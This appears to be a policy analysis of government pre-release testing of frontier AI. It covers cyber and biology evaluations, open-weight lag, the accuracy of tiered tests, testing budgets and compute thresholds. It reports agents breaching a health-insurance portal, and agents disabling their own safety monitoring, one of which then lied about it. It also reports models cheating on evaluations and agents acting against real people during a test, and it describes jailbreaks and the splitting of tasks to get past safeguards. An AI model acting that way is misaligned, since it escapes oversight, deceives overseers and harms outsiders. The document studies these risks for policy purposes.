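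The second kind is closer to a real attack. AISI built a simulated company network and had Mythos try to take it over, a 32-step job that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos completed all the steps in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial equipment. A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version took over the company network in six of ten attempts and completed Cooling Tower in three of ten.

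These results show that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access and told it to attack. The simulations had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

OpenAI has since classed GPT-6 Astra as its first "Critical" model and released it broadly. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cyber if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The classification covers only what the model can do, so the marginal risk of releasing it also depends on how well its safeguards hold.

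Defences prevent less harm than they used to in at least one respect. When the makers of an open-source program repair a flaw, they often publish the repair before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to find the flaw. Doing this quickly used to take considerable skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a group that tracks AI progress, summarises an October 2026 experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such repairs into working attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Ordinary criminals can afford this, so organisations have less time to update.

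Evidence from real attacks is more limited, and the best-documented cases predate Mythos. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Its November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, described a group that had aimed the same tool at about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The intruders got past Claude Code's safeguards by posing as a security firm and splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks.

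The attacker in the second case was already capable, and the campaign relied mainly on ordinary hacking software. The model added labour, which let a few people pursue 30 targets at once. They still had to check its work, because it sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery. Most of these details come only from Anthropic. The episode shows that serious attackers use whatever models they can get, which makes the tests of Mythos more worrying, but it doesn't show how many more successful attacks a model as strong as Mythos would cause.

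### Biological weapons

A laboratory accident or a deliberate attack with a contagious virus could kill far more people than most cyberattacks could, but the evidence on how much AI adds to that risk is much less clear. SecureBio, a group that works on preventing pandemics, argues in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that biological risk is harder to observe and measure than cyber risk. A tester can let a model attack a simulated network and count the steps it completes, but can't ethically let it help a stranger make a dangerous virus.

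The first studies found that AI gave people little help in planning attacks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, describes two from 2024. In one, OpenAI gave some of 100 participants GPT-4 and found at most a mild improvement in their planning, too small to be statistically significant. In the other, the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI. Sara Hooker of Cohere Labs and her co-authors reviewed the literature in 2025 and concluded that existing models posed no immediate risk. They also found that much of the research was speculative or weak in its methods, a criticism that applies to reassuring studies as well as alarming ones.

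The best evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in a fully equipped laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants used harmless materials to work through five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only instruction was safety training and a four-hour course on using AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

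The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

However, the trial was too small to settle much, because so few people in either group succeeded. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a 75 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

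The finer measurements suggest that AI had some effect. The AI group did better in four of the five tasks. The clearest case was growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard of significance. At 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people got through in the AI group than in the other group. In a post hoc analysis of all the tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, though they may still have helped to some degree.

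The participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded a photograph for the AI to examine. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and people learn some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, more easily from a demonstration than from text.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect with models from about the same period. Participants answered difficult biology questions and completed programming tasks, working only on computers, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. The AI models working alone often did better than the novices using AI. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little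 difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

This study also has weaknesses, since only ten people answered most of the written questions and everyone knew whether they had AI. But an effect that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and the two results are compatible. Models released by mid-2025 gave novices a great deal of knowledge, but knowledge was only part of what they lacked. Using exam scores to measure danger will therefore overestimate the marginal risk from novices. A biologist who already has laboratory skills may gain much more from the same answers.

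For that reason, more evidence about experts would be more useful than another trial of novices. For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic tested biologists with doctorates on planning exercises. Those with access to AI averaged 0.64 out of 1 and those without it averaged 0.37, though even the best plans were not fully workable. There seems to be no comparable laboratory trial of experts.

Another difficulty is that participants in the Hong trial mostly used older models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which are several generations behind those on sale in December 2026. One of the researchers who ran the trial reports, in an account published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), that it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that four new frontier models appeared while it was under way. The researcher proposes running such trials about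 twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers apply to each model. This would suit closed models, because their developers can tighten safeguards if a later trial produces worrying results, but the results would come too late for open-weight models, which can't be recalled after release.

Even a clear result on how much a model helps novices would not translate directly into a number of deaths. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Most people who could make a virus don't want to, and an attacker faces further obstacles after the laboratory work. These are opinions, not measurements, but they show why a model's effect on skill is only one part of the estimate.

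Developers have meanwhile become less confident that their models are safe in this respect. Anthropic uses two thresholds: a model crosses the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between the two, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the latest judgment but doubted that the tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

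Outsiders can only partly check these judgments. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and noted that Anthropic's case relied heavily on tests involving human participants, and that its newest automated test for the higher threshold dated from May. Anthropic had also revised the definition of that threshold by the time it published its August *Risk Report*, so readers can't identify a trend just by comparing the verdicts. Still, a developer that reports rising danger in its own product deserves some credence, since it gains little commercially from tighter safeguards that also turn away legitimate biologists.

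### Models that act outside their instructions

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own on a computer, can also do harm that no user asked for. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one of the most serious, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

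On 20 October OpenAI described two more episodes, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitors them for safety. One agent then falsely denied having done so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence, a tendency to push through every obstacle to finish a job, but it had no satisfying explanation.

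The 19 cases are hard to convert into a rate because they include only what OpenAI noticed and chose to publish, and a reader would also need to know how many millions of tasks its agents completed without trouble. That rate would then need to be compared with the rate for human employees or ordinary software doing the same job, since both sometimes cause data breaches. The cases do show that such behaviour also happens outside contrived laboratory tests.

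Much of this risk may also exist before release. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did so from the company's internal system. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that a catastrophe caused by a model's own faulty aims is more likely to come from use inside the company than from use by customers. It rates the expected harm from known faults as low, and a severe hidden fault affecting all of a model's behaviour as very unlikely. One limitation it acknowledges is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behaviour during testing weaker evidence.

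If Anthropic is right that the worst accident involving runaway agents is most likely well before release, a release adds only a modest part of the risk from such agents, and a review just before release would probably come too late to prevent that accident. A release still adds to the risk of smaller accidents, because millions of customers connect agents to email, bank accounts and company databases that no developer would have used in testing.

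### How long a restriction can lower the risk

Holding back a closed model prevents harm only while attackers have no substitute. The usual substitute is an open-weight model, and the measured lag between open-weight and closed models depends on the test. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks, as does the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). AISI measured only cyber ability, comparing GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with older closed models.

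| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | About 3 months |
| Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | 7 months |
| Cyber ability, 16 October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

The lag is longer for the abilities that worry governments most, which strengthens the case for restricting them, but it is shrinking. In internal tests of earlier open models, AISI had put the lag in cyber abilities at 6 to 10 months.

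The lag sets an upper limit on what a restriction can do. If a release would add a constant amount of harm m each month, and an equally capable open-weight model will appear after L months, then a restriction lasting T months prevents about:

m × (the smaller of T and L)

If the open model arrives after six months, a 30-day delay prevents one month's harm out of six. A one-year restriction prevents six months' harm, the same as a six-month restriction, because attackers have another source once the open model arrives. The calculation leaves out what defenders do during the delay. If they repair their systems, the monthly harm m falls, and the benefit continues after the six months.

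The formula also assumes that the open model is only as dangerous as the closed one, but the open model may be more dangerous because its developer can't monitor users or cut them off. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cyber and biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. According to The Decoder, AISI describes open weights as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" but also says they give users privacy, lower costs and independence. A closed model with good safeguards might therefore add little harm on release, while the open model that matches it half a year later adds a lot.

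An average lag can be misleading for a particular model. By Epoch AI's October figure, open-weight models should by then have matched the closed models of March or April, around the time of Mythos Preview. But Mythos was a sudden jump in ability, which may take longer to copy. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, an essay that doubts the danger of Anthropic's Fable 5, still criticises a Wall Street Journal headline saying China had matched Anthropic in cybersecurity. The headline rested on one narrow benchmark and a Chinese security company's claims about its own product, while other tests put Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber well ahead of other models. To estimate how long a restriction will be useful, officials should test the leading open models on the specific ability in question every month or two.

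### The draft order of 2025

On 19 November 2025, the Trump administration circulated a draft executive order against state AI laws (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*). The draft criticized California's new disclosure law as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose significant catastrophic risk. The order Trump signed in December also targeted state laws. According to LawAI's commentary, it directs officials to argue that existing federal law overrides some state AI laws and to draft a bill that would override more.

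Mythos appeared less than five months after the draft, and by June the same president had signed an order setting up reviews of models with dangerous cyber abilities. But "purely speculative" was already wrong about cyber risk when officials wrote it. Anthropic had published its account of the Chinese espionage campaign six days earlier, and AISI had recorded models improving rapidly on its hacking tests for two years, so officials could have seen the risk from the trend without predicting Mythos.

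The failure is narrower than it may seem, because the draft was about catastrophe and Mythos demonstrated only an ability. California's law defines catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that can take over an undefended test network makes such a loss more plausible, but doesn't show that it is likely. The Mythos results also don't settle the risk from biological weapons, where the most careful trial so far found a smaller effect than experts feared.

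People who expected a large effect have been wrong too. Before the results of the novice trial came out, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the group without AI would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5 per cent and nearly 7 per cent.

The draft order is a reason to distrust arguments that treat a danger as imaginary because it has not yet happened. It gives little reason to distrust sceptics who argue from measurements, such as those who point out that AISI's simulated networks had no defenders. They could also be wrong, and AISI is now building tests with active defences that could show it. A sceptic who names the result that would change their mind, as Kapoor and colleagues in effect did in 2024, gives governments something to check before the next release.

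## Whether pre-release tests detect the danger

The value of a review depends heavily on d, the term in the cost-benefit formula for the chance that its tests detect the danger. If the tests can't detect it, the review is just a burden. There is more evidence about d than about most of the other terms, because government testers have examined many models since 2023 and published some of their findings. The testers have been good at finding hacking ability and weak safeguards, but much worse at showing that a model is safe.

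### Three tests of one ability

Mougan and colleagues apply their four criteria for a suitable test (realistic, sensitive, specific and rigorous) to one danger, an attacker using a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing tests in which the model repeatedly attempts hacking tasks in a controlled environment.

HonestCyberEval is the easiest test. Its designers planted flaws in a program and show the model the sections of code that contain them. Real attackers don't get this help, so the test isn't very realistic, but it takes little setup and each attempt is cheap.

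BountyBench tests models in conditions closer to those in which security professionals work. Its tasks cover more stages of an attack, so it can distinguish a model that gets partway from one that gets nowhere, but evaluators have to set up several connected systems and pay for more computing.

CyberGym has the largest and most varied collection of flaws of the three, and it closely reproduces the whole job, from finding a flaw to exploiting it. Its larger number of tasks also makes its scores more reliable, because a few lucky attempts matter less. It appears to be the most expensive.

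Mougan and colleagues compare how burdensome the three tests are, without putting a price on any of them. They conclude that none is unnecessary, because each can provide some level of information that neither of the others could provide with less burden. The three tests don't cover all kinds of cyberattack, and code-breaking, for example, is outside all of them.

### Why the easy test comes first

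HonestCyberEval tests whether a model can exploit a software flaw after being shown where it is. A model that fails is unlikely to succeed when it has to search a whole program for the flaw, so failure is good evidence that the model is not dangerous in this way. Success is only weak evidence of danger, because the test leaves out the hardest part, which is finding the flaw.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose evaluators give an easy test to 1,000 models, of which 100 could carry out the real attack. Of these dangerous models, 99 succeed, but so do 540 of the 900 harmless ones. A model that succeeds therefore has about a 15 per cent chance of being dangerous, up from 10 per cent before the test. Only one of the 361 models that fail is dangerous, which is less than 0.3 per cent.

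OpenAI saw something similar when it tested GPT-5.5, a model from spring 2026. The model succeeded at least once in 16 tries on 14 of 15 simulated network attacks. OpenAI also had it spend days searching for flaws in real, well-protected software, including browsers. It found promising flaws but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated its cyber ability as High, one level below Critical. Someone who looked only at the simulations might have rated it higher.

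This difference is the reason for tiered testing, in which evaluators start with a cheap, easy test and give an expensive, demanding one only to models that don't clearly fail the first. In the example, 361 models fail the easy test and need no further testing. Suppose the demanding test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models that reach it and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Evaluators would then block 116 models, 89 of them dangerous and 27 harmless. They would miss 11 dangerous models, including one that failed the easy test and ten that failed the demanding one.

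The easy test can produce hundreds of false alarms without much harm, because the demanding test will clear most of those models. But nobody will look again at a dangerous model that scores too low on the easy test to raise an alarm. Evaluators therefore have to give a model good tools and instructions, or they may mistake a poor set-up for a lack of ability. The set-up can noticeably affect scores even on ordinary tests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics without a prompt written by its developer.

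Running cheap, easy tests first saves little money with the models that are best at cyber tasks, because they no longer fail those tests. GPT-5.5 solved all of AISI's lower-difficulty tasks, so evaluators might as well start with the hard ones. Cheap tests are still useful for smaller models and for abilities that most models lack.

### How many decisions would be wrong

The same pair of tests would look very different if dangerous models were rarer:

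| | 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous | 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Models blocked | 116 | 39 |
| Harmless models among those blocked | 27 (23%) | 30 (77%) |
| Models cleared | 884 | 961 |
| Dangerous models among those cleared | 11 (1.2%) | 1 (0.1%) |

In both columns, the tests together detect 89 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly block 3 per cent of harmless ones. The columns differ only in the base rate, the share of models that are dangerous to begin with. When dangerous models are rarer, a larger share of blocks are mistakes, but a cleared model is more likely to be harmless. A critic of the tests could correctly cite the 77 per cent of blocks that are mistakes, and a supporter could correctly cite the 0.1 per cent of cleared models that are dangerous.

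These figures assume that the two tests' errors are unrelated, but real tests often share a weakness. For instance, if neither the easy test nor the demanding one includes staff who watch for intruders, a model that could never get past such staff may succeed at both. The demanding test will then correct fewer of the easy test's false alarms.

A government also has to define "dangerous" before it can estimate a base rate. If a dangerous model is one that can take over a small, undefended network, most new frontier models may now qualify, and few blocks would be mistaken. If it is one whose release would lead to a catastrophe, the base rate is probably very low, and blocking every model with strong hacking skills would stop most frontier models, including those whose safeguards work well. Testers therefore need to examine a model's safeguards as well as its abilities.

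### What government testers have found

By the end of 2025, Britain's AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In late 2024, AISI and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

GPT-5.5 is one of the best-documented recent cases. OpenAI says CAISI and AISI each received two versions before launch. One was close to the public version, and the other refused fewer cyber requests so that safeguards would not hide the model's abilities. CAISI found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models at hacking puzzles and finding flaws, but when its experts tested the model by hand, they saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

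That last number is less precise than it looks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports three successes in ten attempts for the same model on the same simulation, and doesn't explain the change. Chance alone could account for it, since that result is compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can sometimes complete the simulation, but too few to rank it against another model with a similar score.

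Scores can also be too high because models cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to read what a model did as well as count its successes, which slows rigorous testing.

AISI's most useful finding about GPT-5.5 was a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's experts found it in six hours. The test exposed a serious weakness and led OpenAI to update its safeguards, which is what a review should do. But AISI did not verify the final version, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how well the update worked.

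OpenAI did more testing for its next family of models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), outside testers looked for gaps, and OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks they reported and retested its safeguards after changing them. It also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a high-end chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards on the strongest model block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before. It also admits that they can hinder harmless users, so the number of false blocks matters for individual requests as well as for whole models.

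CAISI's own detailed reports from 2026 are about Chinese open-weight models that were already public, so they could not affect the decision to release them. In April, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it to be about eight months behind the frontier. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 shows why independent testing is worth having. Z.ai had placed its model between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test CAISI had written. Models may have seen a public test's questions during training, and a private test avoids this.

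The same assessment shows how much the results depend on the choice of task. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests in CAISI's set of 30, but none of the ten tasks that involved building a working exploit with no stated criminal purpose. The results for the openly malicious requests alone would have made the safeguards look fairly good.

CAISI dated the report 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the model, but the text gives the company's market value on 17 July, so CAISI must still have been editing it a month after the release. A competent set of cyber tests therefore seems to barely fit into the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows. Laboratory trials with human participants take too long, as the novice trial described earlier took more than a year. For biology, a 30-day review has to rely on quicker substitutes, such as written questions.

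Tests for chemical weapons risks are also at an early stage. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a set of tests meant to help agencies judge models' risks in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Realistic testing can be dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in which AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI tests models with some safety filters off and access to the open internet, because tests in a closed environment can't reveal everything a model could do outside it. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) and tightened the security of its testing systems.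 The burden of a realistic test therefore includes the precautions needed to run it safely, and possibly some harm to outsiders.

### Staff and money

A government may learn little from the tests it mandates if it has nobody to run them. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, considers CAISI's budget of about $15 million a year too small for reliable and systematic testing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives a lower figure of $10 million, about an eighth of what CAISI's British counterpart receives. Sexton, an adviser at the centre-left think tank Third Way, wants Congress to provide at least $100 million. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, has called for the same sum.

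The difference in funding would matter most for biology. The novice trial cost $1.9 million, so CAISI's entire $15 million would pay for seven of them. With $100 million, CAISI could run two a year, as one of the trial's researchers has proposed, and have more than $95 million left.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST took over temporarily. CAISI still had no permanent director in November. By then it had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

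In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The administration has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might alter or play down the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to Trump could bring it more money. Congress might provide a more lasting solution. In June a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

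The most important test under Trump's order is the classified cyber benchmark, not anything CAISI runs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises having the NSA both set and apply this benchmark, because no outside expert can catch a mistake. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training models on them, but outsiders can't tell whether the benchmark is realistic or whether every new model already scores near the top. The administration has also declined to produce key documents about its testing framework, despite an agreement that followed a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

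As a compromise, the federation proposes that research centres the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the tests. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The checks would take some time and money, but they would provide a second opinion without making the test questions public.

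A testing requirement can achieve little if the testing agency is short of staff. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to submit models to CAISI before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. If the testers don't finish, the release has been delayed without anyone learning much about the model. More money would not immediately fix every problem, because, as Khan notes, evaluators have no agreed way of measuring some of the dangers on OpenAI's list, including loss of control over a model.

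### What a clearance cannot cover

Even a well-run test measures one version of a model, with particular tools and a particular amount of computing. AISI usually limits a model to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each short cyber task, so that it can compare results over time. It allowed up to 100 million for its simulated attacks and found that Mythos Preview's scores were still rising at that limit. An attacker with enough money can use more tokens, and may also have better software for directing the model. A model that fails a task before release could therefore succeed at it a few months later without any change to the model.

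Developers also update their models. The newer version of Mythos that AISI tested in the spring did clearly better than the one it had tested a month earlier. If the government clears a model after testing an early copy, the results, even if accurate, may not apply to the version the developer releases. So officials have some reason to ask for models close to their final form.

The tests go out of date quickly. AISI's short cyber tasks would take a human expert up to 12 hours, and the best models of spring 2026 completed nearly all of the longest ones. In February, AISI estimated that the length of task a model could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a new test with tasks four times as long as models can manage today would be too easy in a little over nine months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend, so this could happen sooner. A one-off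 grant to build better tests would not be enough, because somebody has to keep replacing them.

Safeguards can also fail after a model is cleared. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and in June another company's report of a jailbreak led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Testers might spend a week looking for weaknesses, but a much larger number of users can keep looking for as long as the model is available. Users of open-weight models don't need a jailbreak because they can remove the safeguards.

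Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is not a guarantee of good behaviour afterwards.

Some errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, which makes a model look too strong. In a set of short challenges by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.5 averaged 98 per cent on simulated network attacks but only 54 per cent on challenges that involved evading detection. A tight limit on computing has the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

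### Should weak tests stop governments from gating releases?

These limits support a good case against gating, which means making a release depend on a test result. If the true chance of detection is 30 per cent instead of 90, the break-even probability triples. Clearance could also do harm if customers treat it as a guarantee and become careless. And a government that blocks a model because of a poor test imposes a large burden based on very little information. On this view, governments should let developers release their models and concentrate on the harm people actually cause with them.

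Supporters of testing draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that the tests are weak partly because governments have spent so little on them, and that more money could raise d. Sexton wants mandatory vetting before release and continued evaluations afterwards, and describes a finding of safety as "an assessment, not a scientific fact". Monitoring after release would catch some of the dangers that the first test missed, including new jailbreaks and better tools. OpenAI plans to keep searching automatically for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 for as long as it is in use.

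The argument against gating is strongest where a single score would decide the matter and that score is a poor guide to real harm, as with written biology questions. It is weaker for cyber reviews, which can find specific flaws that developers can fix. AISI needed six hours to find a flaw in GPT-5.5's safeguards, and OpenAI could start repairing it without proof that the model was safe or dangerous. A short review to find flaws and retest the repairs can be worthwhile even if the testers' overall verdict is unreliable.

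Monitoring is a reasonable substitute for a better test only if someone can act on what it reveals, so it works much better for closed models than for open-weight ones. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated three weeks after the model became available to download.

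## Which models the threshold catches

Testers examine only the models above a release threshold, so even an excellent test can't catch a dangerous model below it. An auditor can check a threshold by listing recent models, noting which ones it covers, and judging which are dangerous. One kind of mistake is a harmless model above the threshold, which goes through a review it didn't need and will probably pass. The other is a dangerous model below the threshold, which reaches the public without any government test.

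Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, five of them dangerous. A high threshold covers eight models, including three of the dangerous ones. A low threshold covers 40, including all five. The low threshold adds 30 unnecessary reviews and two useful ones, so it is better if examining one more dangerous model is worth more than 15 unnecessary reviews. Tests can detect only the dangerous models that the threshold covers. If they detect 89 per cent of those, as in the earlier example, they detect 53 per cent of all dangerous models under the high threshold.

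Governments have drawn the line by training compute, measured ability, company size, and comparison with the best models of the day.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have decimal places. The EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26 are totals, however long the training takes. Policy papers, including the comparison by CSIS, often mistakenly expand the term as operations "per second", which measures a chip's speed.

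For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to read the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10^11 and 1.56 × 10^13 gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Epoch AI's figure. That is almost four times the EU's threshold and well under California's.

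Outsiders can do this calculation only if the developer publishes both numbers, and many don't. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from the hardware and the length of the training run, or from benchmark scores. When it tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its list from around mid-2025 has 33 models above 10^25, but it rated only nine of the estimates as precise and could not rule out another 22 models. The list puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, while CSIS, using Epoch AI's data from May 2026, places it above 10^26. A developer knows its own total, but a regulator can't easily check it without access to the company's records.

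The 2025 list also shows both kinds of mistake. It includes Inflection-2, a chatbot model from 2023, and three video generators. None of these is an obvious tool for breaking into a hospital's network. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models of the time, such as o3-mini, probably fell below 10^25, although they were unusually good at programming.

Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how many models the thresholds might cover later. Kumar and Manning (2025) give 90 per cent ranges for all large general-purpose models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts only notable models, such as record-setting or widely cited ones, and its ranges span scenarios from disappointing progress to booming investment.

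| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's data, May 2026 (as counted by CSIS) | About 18 | 3 |
| Forecast for 2026 (Kumar and Manning) | 77 | 24 |
| Forecast for the start of 2027 (Epoch AI) | – | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Forecast for the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Forecast for 2030 (Epoch AI) | – | 235 (61 to 528) |

The count for May 2026 is almost certainly too low. The three models counted as above 10^26 are Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, all from 2025. Mythos and GPT-5.5 are missing, probably because their developers have not published enough for a confident estimate. This lack of information makes it hard for anyone outside the companies to check which models cross California's threshold, though the law applies whether or not they can.

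A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year because developers use more and more compute for training. In 2020 only two models had used more than 10^23 operations, the level at which the EU's basic documentation duties now begin. Developers released more than 40 such models in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and by May 2025 there were at least 324. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the largest model's compute would be about a tenth of the compute used by the largest model 18 months later.

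A legislature can start with a higher threshold, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that one set above today's largest models would cover no models until developers reach a scale where new abilities are difficult to predict. A threshold set at the level of the largest models may come too late, because some of these could already be dangerous. A threshold below them is the most cautious choice but may burden developers unnecessarily.

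### Why a small model can be dangerous

Better methods also let developers get the same ability from less training. Over time, a fixed threshold can therefore cover more harmless models while models with dangerous abilities fall below it.

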